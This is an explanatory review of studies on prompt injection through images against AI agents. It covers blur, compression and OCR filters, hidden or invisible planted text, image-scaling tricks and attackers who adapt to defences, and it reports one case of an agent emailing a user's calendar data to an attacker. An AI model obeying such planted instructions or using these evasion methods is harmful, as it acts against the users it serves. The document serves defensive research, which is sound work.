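An attacker who has made a picture that diverts an agent can keep reusing it. The agent's owner can try to spoil that picture by shrinking, blurring or compressing everything the model sees, so that a planted sentence becomes too indistinct to read. Like a CAPTCHA designer, the owner is deliberately creating a legibility gap, but here the owner's own agent is the machine that must fail to read the text.

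### What each treatment removes

Shrinking (downsampling) an image replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with their averages. Halving the width and height reduces a letter from 16 pixels high to 8, and thin strokes a pixel apart merge into grey. Enlarging the image again doesn't restore the strokes.

Gaussian blur keeps the picture's size but replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The width of the blur, σ, sets how far the averaging reaches. Where dark strokes and light gaps repeat every λ pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast between them by

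exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

In type 20 pixels high, strokes repeat very roughly every 10 pixels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves about 45% of their contrast, but one with σ = 5 pixels leaves less than 1%. If the letters are twice as large, the σ = 5 blur leaves 29%.

JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size q, so any pattern weaker than q/2 disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps. Black letters on a white page are strong patterns and usually survive with some smudging, whereas adversarial perturbations are much fainter. Researchers first proposed using JPEG compression against these perturbations to protect image classifiers.

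These treatments affect the shop's text as well as the attacker's. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy an agent loses when its pictures are severely shrunk and nobody is attacking it. They used a purifier, a program that adds random noise to a picture and then has an image generator remove it, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation as well. At the picture's original size, the purifier lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 4.0 percentage points. When they first shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, as existing purifiers do, the loss was 35.7 points. On shop pages, where the agent only had to choose a product from its photo, shrinking raised the loss from 3.0 points to 16.5.

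A general test of image understanding can miss this kind of damage. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, ran a similar purifier in front of Qwen2-VL, an openly available model. It stopped every perturbation attack they tried, with these effects on ordinary work:

| Test | Score without purifier | Score with purifier |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures (MMBench) | 85.1 | 82.7 |
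| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 84.0 | 40.5 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.6 | 18.4 |
| Web pages (VisualWebBench) | 60.7 | 17.8 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 93.3 | 14.0 |

The defence barely reduces performance in the first row, but it reduces it more in the last two, which cover the kind of work an agent does when it fills in forms or compares prices.

### Small, faint and damaged text

The most detailed measurements on readable text come from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who work at Cisco. In their April 2026 study, they took 1,000 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and drew each one in black type on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They told the model to follow the instructions in the image, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained anything that could help with the harmful request. These are the attack success rates at five of the twelve letter sizes, and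 for the same requests as typed text:

| Letter size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

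Success rose steeply from 6 pixels and levelled off by 10 to 12. For Mistral-Large-3, two extra pixels made the difference between 15% and 68%. (GPT-4o and Claude complied far more often with typed requests than with pictures of any size, which is why some defences turn untrusted text into an image on purpose.)

The researchers also tested 20-pixel text under ten conditions, one of them undamaged. These are six of the ten:

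| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Contrast halved | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Moderate blur (σ = 2) | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Heavy blur (σ = 5) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

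Random noise, inverted colours and a grey background made little difference. Qwen3-VL's rate for undamaged 20-pixel text was 48.2% in one part of the study and 43.4% in the other, so gaps of a few points probably mean nothing.

Heavy blur nearly eliminated successful attacks on Claude, but Mistral-Large-3 still complied with more than a quarter of the requests. An owner who tuned the blur for one model and then switched to another could lose most of the protection without noticing. Rotation roughly halved attack success rates for three of the models, including Claude, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable. People read tilted text easily, so this is a legibility gap, but an owner can hardly use it, because if every screenshot is tilted by 30 degrees, the attacker can tilt the planted text 30 degrees the other way.

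These rates don't carry over directly to agents, because the models had no other task. An agent's user has asked for something, and a planted instruction has to compete with that request. The requests in the study were also openly harmful, so a low rate can mean that the model read the text and refused. GPT-4o complied with only 5.7% of requests in 28-pixel type, which it could surely read. The researchers also switched off the cloud provider's safety filters for three of the models, which should have raised the rates.

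### Failing to read and refusing

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) separated the two explanations. For each kind of damage, they chose 50 requests that had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as damaged pictures. They then made small changes that left the pictures looking much the same to a person but made them easier for the models to read.

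With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o had failed to read 35 of the 50 requests and refused 10. After the changes, it failed to read only 10 and refused 28. One attack succeeded, and in the remaining cases GPT-4o misread the request or missed the point. The main protection had shifted from unreadable text to GPT-4o's refusals.

The outcome was worse for models that refused less. On heavily blurred text, Claude's attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% as its empty replies fell from 39 to 14, and Mistral-Large-3's attack success rate rose from 52% to 72%. An agent's owner should probably expect results closer to these than to GPT-4o's, because a model has far less reason to refuse an instruction to follow a link or add an item to a basket than a request for help with a crime.

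Some of the gains may come from testing only requests that had already failed on GPT-4o and Claude, since a few of the 50 would probably have succeeded on a second try without any changes. But that can hardly explain a drop in reading failures from 35 to 10. Each picture took about two and a half hours of computing, though an attacker has to make it only once.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara changed the pictures after damaging them, but an attacker has to change a picture before the agent's owner blurs it. The blur then acts on the attacker's changes as well as on the letters, and the study doesn't show that the changes would survive this. It does show that a model can read text that looks illegible, which matters if an attacker plants tiny or blurred text to escape people's notice.

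### When the user has asked for something else

In September 2026, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested planted text against newer models with a real task to compete with. The user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attack succeeded only if the model instead called a particular tool with exactly the details the attacker had chosen, for example to transfer money. The researchers varied the size and contrast of the planted text:

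| Planted text | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (sized to fill one line, full contrast) | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 8 pixels | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 12 pixels | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 16 pixels | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 24 pixels | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Reduced contrast | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Almost no contrast with the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently had no trouble with tiny or faint text, so an owner could not have relied on size or faintness to protect an agent built on it. The other two models followed small or faint instructions much less often, but the table doesn't show whether they failed to read them. Large scans may be shrunk before a model processes them, which could make 8-pixel letters illegible. Or both models may have read the text but given less weight to a faint line than to a bold one. In that case the protection depends on how these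 models weigh text, which may change in the next version.

Chen and colleagues also applied some simple defences to the injections that had worked:

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 24% | 21% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge again | 25% | 4% | 57% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 11% | 36% | 14% |

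Halving the resolution worked very well for GPT-5.5, but neither image treatment came close to stopping attacks on all three models. A short written instruction worked better than both treatments on Claude and Gemini, but worse than both on GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only attack success, not how many of the users' questions the models could still answer from the degraded scans.

The researchers developed the injections against undefended models and did not revise them for any of these defences, so all the rates apply only to an attacker who does not adapt.

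### Attackers who allow for the treatment

The available tests against adaptive attackers use adversarial perturbations instead of readable text. JPEG compression should work best against perturbations, since they are faint and detailed.

Mild image processing may not stop even a fixed attack. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), attackers altered a product image on a shop page so that the agent would choose that product. Mild JPEG compression, slight blur and moderate noise each left the attack success rate above 75%, while the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages stayed at 89.3% or higher.

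Lin and colleagues tried a stronger JPEG setting on similar pages, each with five products. The agent picked the right product on 40.0% of attacked pages when the attacker had prepared the images to survive JPEG compression in general but did not know about the defence. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker knew about the defence and tuned the images against it. Adding random noise did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%. They also cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attacker who allowed for the compression raised it to 53.3%.

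An attacker can also do damage without knowing the exact JPEG quality a defence uses. In another test by Lin and colleagues, on questions about text in photographs, the defence compressed images at quality 20. The model's accuracy was 70.6% against an attack that allowed for qualities from 60 to 95. When they added an attack that allowed for every quality from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

JPEG compression still helped in *DRIFT* (2026), which attacked models that control robots. Fairly strong compression reduced the attack success rate to 2%, and an attacker who took the compression into account raised it only to 28.7%, well below the rate with no defence. The study recommends JPEG as a lightweight way to reduce the risk, but not as a general defence against attackers who adapt.

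The purifier did better than JPEG in the shop test. Without shrinking the page, it kept the agent's accuracy at 87.5% against an attacker who did not know about it. Against one who did, accuracy was 57.5%, or 80.8% with a stronger version of the purifier. Lin and colleagues treat the last two figures as upper limits, because a better attack might lower them. This is respectable protection, but only against perturbations. The purifier leaves ordinary text readable, which makes it practical for agents but also means that it does not remove a planted sentence in ordinary type.

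An attacker who uses readable text also has a much easier job. A larger typeface may be enough to keep a sentence legible after blurring, whereas an attacker who uses a perturbation has to calculate one that survives JPEG compression.

### Blurring only the suspicious text

If blurring everything costs too much, the owner could blur only the text that looks like an attack. TaCo-Guard, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Devil in the Lens*, works this way. It was built for smart glasses, whose wearers may walk past a hostile sign. The system has three steps:

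1. An OCR program finds the text in the picture and reads it.
2. A small language model gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The system blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and passes the picture on to the main model.

Li and colleagues tested the TaCo-Guard defence on 12 models against six kinds of attack. Before the defence, Qwen3-VL-235B gave wrong exit directions and called unsafe stairs safe in every test case. The defence cut those rates to 11.5% and 15.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had obeyed every sign telling it not to do its job, but obeyed 3.8% of them with the defence. The highest remaining rate across all models and attacks was 23.0%, for Claude Sonnet on the stairs.

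These reductions are larger than those from most of the whole-image treatments, but the test was small. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 pictures per result. With that few, even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of around 10%. Also, nobody rewrote the signs to get a low score from the language model.

TaCo-Guard's first two steps depend on reading the text well. If the OCR program misses a sign, the system has nothing to score and leaves the sign untouched. The blur is only meant to delete text that the system has already judged. Painting a solid box over the text may work better, because it would leave the model nothing to recover, whereas Mistral-Large-3 still followed 26.7% of heavily blurred requests in the Cisco tests.

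Li and colleagues say blurring has a limited effect on normal use because their system blurs selectively, but they give no measurement. They acknowledge that aggressive blurring could remove useful information. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. Masking all text protected their models best, but it also removed the street and shop signs that a navigation system needs. Masking only text that contained certain keywords kept the signs but let through attacks that avoided those words.

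Choosing where to blur by location alone doesn't help much, because the parts of an image that an attacker most wants to change are also the parts that the agent most needs to read. When Lin and colleagues purified only the text in a photograph, the model lost about as much accuracy as when they purified the whole picture. Purifying everything except the text had almost no effect on accuracy.

### Better readers

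Simple arithmetic shows why degrading the whole screen is so difficult. Suppose the model can read letters that are at least r pixels high, and the owner shrinks every screenshot by a factor s. Planted text of height t becomes unreadable if

s × t < r

The agent can still read the smallest legitimate text it needs, of height u, if

s × u ≥ r

Shrinking can hide planted text without hiding text the agent needs only if the planted text is smaller than everything the agent has to read. An attacker who copies the size of the page's small print is therefore safe from this defence at any setting.

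For example, if the model can read letters no smaller than 8 pixels (r = 8) and the small print is 12 pixels, the owner can shrink the page to two-thirds of its size, which hides planted text below 12 pixels. If the next model can read 6-pixel letters, the same setting lets through anything of 9 pixels or more, and the owner has to shrink the page further to restore the old protection. Every improvement in reading has this effect, and developers keep making models better at reading because customers want agents that can read small print. An owner who relies on degradation also has to forgo Anthropic's zoom action and the full-resolution screenshots that OpenAI recommends, or degrade those images too.

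Comparisons between models partly support the idea that models that read text in images better are easier to attack. Ling and colleagues planted printed instructions in simulated streets and buildings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed only 16% to 35% of them, while most of the other models followed more than 70%. The researchers thought this might be because Haiku reads such text less well. Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. But reading ability can't explain everything. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are strong models, but they followed small or faint instructions far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Their developers may have trained them to resist such instructions, which would protect an agent without making it worse at reading.

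Physical distance has the same effect as shrinking an image, but the protection can be temporary. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B followed 66.7% of printed instructions from one metre away and 28.6% from two and a half metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26.2% to zero. But a person wearing smart glasses can walk closer to a sign, and Ling and colleagues point out that a sign on a vehicle's planned route becomes larger and clearer as the vehicle approaches. On a screen, an agent can get a clearer view in a similar way by scrolling, zooming or opening a picture at full size.

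Degrading images is more promising for agents that don't need to read. An agent that sorts holiday photos by what they show could work from small, blurred copies, since it doesn't need any text in them. Even for an agent that does read, modest shrinking removes planted text smaller than the legitimate small print, so an attacker has to use larger letters, which a person is more likely to notice. This helps only if someone looks at the same image as the model. Shrinking can also make hidden text easier for a model to read, as it did in the pictures Li, Cai and Wang tested.

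## Filters and human reviewers that see different text from the agent

An owner who doesn't want to degrade every page can instead put a filter in front of the agent. A typical filter extracts the screenshot's text by OCR, scores that text for signs of a planted instruction, and either blocks the page or passes it to the agent.

To stop an attack, the filter has to read the planted text and also recognise it as hostile. If it reads the text with probability r, and recognises it with probability j once it has read it, the share of attacks it catches is

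r × j

With r = 0.95 and j = 0.7, for example, the filter catches about 67%, and perfect reading would raise that only to 70%. In a detector gap, the agent can read the text but the filter can't, so r is zero and j makes no difference. TaCo-Guard's selective blurring has the same weakness.

### Two filters for screenshots

SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues published in April 2026, combines two checks that use only the screenshot, without the user's request or the page's code.

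The first check ignores the text and measures how varied the image is. At each pixel, the program calculates the size of the brightness gradient, g, which is large at a sharp edge and close to zero in a flat area. It then takes the variance of g over the whole image:

φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

Busy web pages have a high φ. Du and colleagues observed that pages with injected content tend to be unusually smooth, so SnapGuard treats a screenshot as suspicious if its φ is below 4,450, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two hostile ones scored 457 and 2,672.

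For the second check, SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and again on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which brings out pale text. It then searches the combined text for prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override earlier instructions.

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks, averaged over eight types, and raised false alarms on 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of harmless single images. It took 1.81 seconds per image and needed no graphics processor. GPT-4o, when asked to spot injections, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. If an agent reads 200 pages a day and four are hostile, SnapGuard at these rates would miss one or two attacks and block about 27 harmless pages each day.

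Without the inverted copy, SnapGuard caught 57% of attacks, nine percentage points fewer than with it. The difference roughly indicates how much hostile text on the page the ordinary OCR missed.

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) replaces the OCR program with a general multimodal model. The model receives the image, four worked examples (two harmless and two hostile) and an instruction to examine the image as a security researcher would. It labels the image benign, suspicious or malicious, and the filter counts both of the last two as attacks. For pages that an attacker has altered with faint computed noise, the filter uses a special prompt that has the model inspect the image's texture, read the text, and then check whether the two are consistent.

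Li and Li tried three models on 2,000 hostile images and 500 of the noisy pages:

| Model | Hostile images caught | Noisy pages caught, special prompt | Noisy pages caught, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.9% | 99.8% | 66.2% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 96.9% | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 67.0% | 10.2% |

None of the models raised a false alarm on 1,072 harmless images, but this is weak evidence about false alarms in practice because 1,000 of the images were photographs of yoga poses, which are very different from the shop pages and forms an agent sees. Gemini wrongly flagged 30 of 120 harmless text samples, which did include emails and web content. The image test may also have been easy, since a much cruder filter that searched OCR output for phrases on a fixed list caught 88.3% of the same hostile images without a false alarm.

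Li and Li also report that SnapGuard flagged every harmless image, but they tested a substitute that used different image statistics and had no text check, so the result is poor evidence about SnapGuard itself. They acknowledge that MPIDetector adds delay and computation but don't measure either.

### The agent's own model as the reader

MPIDetector suggests that the owner could close the detector gap by having the filter read images with a copy of the agent's own model. If the filter and the agent receive the same image at the same size, the filter should be able to read whatever the agent can.

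The two copies may still differ from run to run. Suppose the model reads a certain faint line with probability q each time, independently. The filter then misses the line while the agent reads it with probability

q × (1 − q)

This peaks at 25% when q is 0.5 and falls to about 2% when q is 0.98. The filter also has to check every image the agent uses, including close-ups from zooming.

This arrangement also exposes the filter to the attack. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026) asked a model to copy out an injected passage without following its instructions. When the passage told the model to replace its answer with other text, the model did so in 89 of 90 responses. A filter that relied on such a transcript would have received the attacker's chosen text instead of the injected passage. If the agent and the filter are the same model, an instruction that works on one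 has a good chance of working on the other.

Reading the text more accurately may not help much. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard with several readers, using the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The ordinary OCR program scored about 0.75. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both reached 0.76, but took about 16 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for the OCR program. Du and colleagues cite research in which delays of more than four seconds noticeably annoyed users. With good readers, then, SnapGuard's main limitation was its rules for judging the text.

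Those rules have to work without the user's request, which often determines whether an instruction is hostile. A line telling the reader to confirm a payment belongs on the page if the user is buying something, but not if the user only asked for a summary. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) therefore defines an injection by the request and screenshot together, and points out that no classifier given only OCR text can detect a conflict between them. Neither SnapGuard nor MPIDetector receives the request.

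Filters have the same difficulty when they receive the text directly and there is nothing to misread. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's injection classifiers on 8,400 professional-looking emails. Some emails contained an ordinary request to the user, while others falsely claimed that the user had already authorised an action. Given a random email of each kind, one classifier rated the false claim as more suspicious 43% of the time and the other 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

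Even a filter that reads and judges text correctly is of limited use if the agent still receives the original image. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini extract the text of a scanned document and leave out anything that looked like an injection. They then gave the agent's model both the cleaned text and the original scan, which still contained the injected instruction. Attacks succeeded 19% to 46% of the time across the three models they tested, compared with 47% to 85% without a defence.

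### Text that people do not see

People also act as filters when they check a page before giving it to an agent or watch the agent work, but even an attentive person can only catch what is visible. People may also not be very reliable at this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), interviews with 12 people about everyday AI use suggested that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

Human-invisible text, the reverse of a CAPTCHA, takes several forms, which need different fixes.

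The simplest form is faint text. Perplexity's Comet browser lets users ask questions about screenshots of web pages. Brave hid instructions in a page by making the text nearly the same colour as the background, and Comet passed them to its model without separating them from the user's question. The model could then carry them out with the browser's tools. Filters that clean the page's typed text would not have helped, because the instructions reached the model through the screenshot. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it three weeks later.

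A filter that raises contrast before OCR, as SnapGuard does, should catch some faint text. Brave recommended changes to how the browser works, such as keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Brave also found that plainly visible text could redirect the agent in Fellou, another AI browser. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's page, so they had little chance to read the text first.

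In the second form, the person and the model see different versions of an image. Many systems shrink large pictures before giving them to a model, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels in a predictable way. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a picture can look harmless at full size but contain a legible instruction once shrunk. The attack worked on the web interface, programming interface and command-line tool for Google's Gemini, on Google Assistant, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

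In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the agent emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken picture that the model received, and it was set to approve actions without asking the user. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user only the full-size picture, so a careful user would have checked the wrong image.

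Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users exactly what the model receives. It does not recommend simply looking for a safer shrinking method, because the attack isn't limited to common methods. It considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. An OCR filter has to read the image after all resizing, or it will check a different picture from the one the agent gets. Shrinking screenshots as a defence could itself reveal this kind of hidden text.

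The third form uses characters that screens don't display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes some of these. *Reverse CAPTCHA* used them to hide instructions in 30 trivia questions, telling the model to give an answer other than the correct one. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 responses under various conditions.

Without tools or a hint that anything was hidden, the models followed the hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% in some cases, because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. The models also differed in which characters they could use. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions hidden with one method and almost none hidden with the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed up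 to 100% of those hidden with the second method.

These high rates show what the models could do if their instructions explained the hidden text. An attacker who controls only a web page usually can't supply such an explanation through a trusted channel, so the low rates without hints are more relevant to ordinary browsing. Invisible characters also don't appear in screenshots, so an agent that works only from screenshots never receives them, but one that also receives emails or page text as characters may.

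Using software to remove invisible characters before they reach the model would be more reliable than training the model to ignore them. But deleting every one would damage text in several Indian scripts and break up some emoji, so *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends a filter that targets suspicious patterns.

### How hidden text can be and still work

An attacker who makes text in a picture fainter risks hiding it from the model too. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, measured this with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to choose the right breed from four options, and planted text told it to choose a particular wrong one. Zhu limited how far the planted text could change any colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. These are the best results at each limit:

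| Largest permitted change | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% |
| 16 | 65.4% |
| 32 | 76.6% |

The model, LLaVA-NeXT-72B, was large for an openly available model at the time. In a preliminary test with clearly visible text, all the models Zhu tried could read the words, but the smaller ones didn't follow them. That could even make the smaller models useful as filters.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, found a similar trade-off with GPT-4-turbo and photographs of everyday scenes. Instructions in bright purple worked 73% to 100% of the time, depending on their wording. When the researchers blended the letters into the picture pixel by pixel, no more than 10% worked. Letters in a single colour slightly brighter than the surrounding area worked up to 64% of the time. In a separate test of purple text at five small sizes, the success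 rate fell from 38% at the largest to zero at the smallest.

Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that defenders can exploit this trade-off, because an attacker who wants reliable results has to use text that a person or a simple filter is more likely to spot. This is reasonable, but neither study measured how many people would notice the text, so the point at which hiding it starts to reduce the attack's success rate is unknown. The models in Nagaraja and colleagues' tests also had no other task, which probably made them easier to divert.

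The trade-off between hiding text from people and getting a model to obey it depends on how well the model reads. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the faintest text almost as often as text at full contrast, so an attacker targeting that model can make the text very hard for people to see with little loss of effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never obeyed the faintest text, so people still have an advantage with some models.

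### Ordinary notices with a harmful destination

A planted message can be in plain view and look ordinary. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a set of test pages built around ordinary pop-up notices in clear type. The notices prompt visitors to prove that they are human, sign in, allow notifications or install a browser extension. Each has a single button that downloads a file, opens a sign-in form controlled by the attacker, or opens a page with a permission request. The button's destination is in the page's code and doesn't appear in the screenshot.

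The researchers tested two kinds of agent, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small openly available model. A computer-use agent receives only screenshots, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counted as a success only if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission before any alarm stopped it.

The fixed attacker used the same notices against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internal weights. A language model revised the notice's wording and the page's appearance using the defence's feedback, in at most ten rounds per page. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences:

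| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (a detector trained on web attacks) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (compares each action with the user's task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples of careful behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

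Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across all 11 defences for the browser-use agent and all 10 for the computer-use agent, about the same as with no defence. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed notices, which succeeded about 81% and 78% of the time on average, so adapting the attacks mattered mainly against the few defences that had seemed to work.

SnapGuard was the clearest example, since nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check. On the browser-use pages, most screenshots fell below the threshold because they had plain borders. SnapGuard therefore stopped these attacks mostly without recognising anything wrong with the notices, and the adaptive attacker could usually get past it by changing how the page looked.

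The same defences did far better on older test pages whose pop-ups openly stated the harmful task. On those pages, WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced successful attacks on the browser-use agent to zero. An owner who had tested only on them would have no reason to expect the results in the table.

An 8-billion-parameter model is probably easier to mislead than the leading commercial models, which the researchers did not test. They tried the successful pages, without further changes, on two other open models with 12 and 30 billion parameters, and the pages worked more than 80% of the time against every defence. On the other hand, the attacker had only ten rounds, so a more persistent one might do better than 92%.

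Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found much the same pattern in text defences. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get harmful answers from a model. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence and had a large computing budget succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were filters that received the exact characters, so misread text could not explain their failure. Attacks got past three of these filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

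Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. The attacker in these tests could see the filter's confidence score, which real attackers often can't. But entrants in a competition of over 500 people, some with only limited feedback, also beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using against unsophisticated attacks, and recommend judging a defence by how well it holds up when people try hard to break it.

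Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own notices. The retrained detector stopped every fixed attack on both agents, but it also raised false alarms on similar pop-ups that had legitimate notices and no harmful destination. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% before retraining to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The detector had apparently learned to reject pop-ups in general. The researchers did not test the retrained detector against new adaptive attacks.

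This outcome is hard to avoid for any filter that works from the screenshot. Suppose a genuine sign-in notice and a fake one look exactly alike, and the user's request is the same in both cases. The filter then receives identical inputs, so

P(alarm | fake notice) = P(alarm | genuine notice)

A filter that reads only the text shown on the page can't catch 90% of the fake notices without also blocking 90% of the genuine ones, because the fake and genuine pages differ only in where the button leads. Better OCR wouldn't change this, and neither would using the agent's own model to read the page or asking a person to look at it.

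## Turning untrusted text into pictures

A filter has to decide which text is hostile, and sometimes the page alone isn't enough to tell. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a defence called Pictionary, which avoids that decision by turning all untrusted text into pictures before the model reads it. This helps because models are generally less likely to follow instructions in a picture than typed ones.

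### One email's path through the system

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email, and the email contains a line telling the agent to transfer money.

1. The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the descriptions of the available tools reach the model as typed text.
2. The model calls the tool that fetches email.
3. The tool returns the email as characters, including the planted line.
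4. A renderer draws the characters in black on a white background, about 65 to a line, without removing or rewording anything.
5. The agent's software gives the model the picture instead of the characters, and the model writes its summary from the picture.

The software turns every tool result into pictures because it generally can't identify which ones an attacker controls. Long results have to be split into pages, each drawn as a separate picture. When the researchers drew each result as a single tall picture instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 14% of a set of tasks with long outputs, often because Anthropic's API rejected the picture. It completed 99% with separate pages and 90% with typed text.

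Unlike blurring, Pictionary requires the agent to read all the text, because otherwise its summary will be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had ten models transcribe pages shown as images, nine got more than 99% of the words right and the tenth got 97.2%. Pictionary therefore depends mainly on a modality gap rather than a legibility gap.

When the researchers gave six models a typed instruction and a contradictory one in a picture, the models followed the typed one at least twice as often (Claude Haiku 4.5) and up to 300 times as often (Kimi-K2.6). The higher figure is very imprecise because it implies that Kimi obeyed the picture about once in 420 queries. When the picture contained the only instruction, all six models nearly always followed it.

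Some other defences put special markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can imitate those markers. With Pictionary, an attacker can put any words in the picture but can't make them reach the agent as typed text.

### Fixed attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject combines four documents with 14 unwanted tool calls, such as sending money or deleting a file. AgentDojo has agents work through several steps with simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tools. The researchers used the same seven attack texts throughout. These are the attack success rates for six of the models:

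| Model | DirectInject, typed | DirectInject, pictured | AgentDojo, typed | AgentDojo, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |

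Rendering text as an image never made a model more vulnerable, but the remaining risk varied widely between models. With rendering, every DirectInject attack failed against GPT-5.4 mini, while attacks on Grok 4.3 still succeeded in nearly two-thirds of cases. Rendering could add little protection for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 because they resisted almost all the attacks even as typed text.

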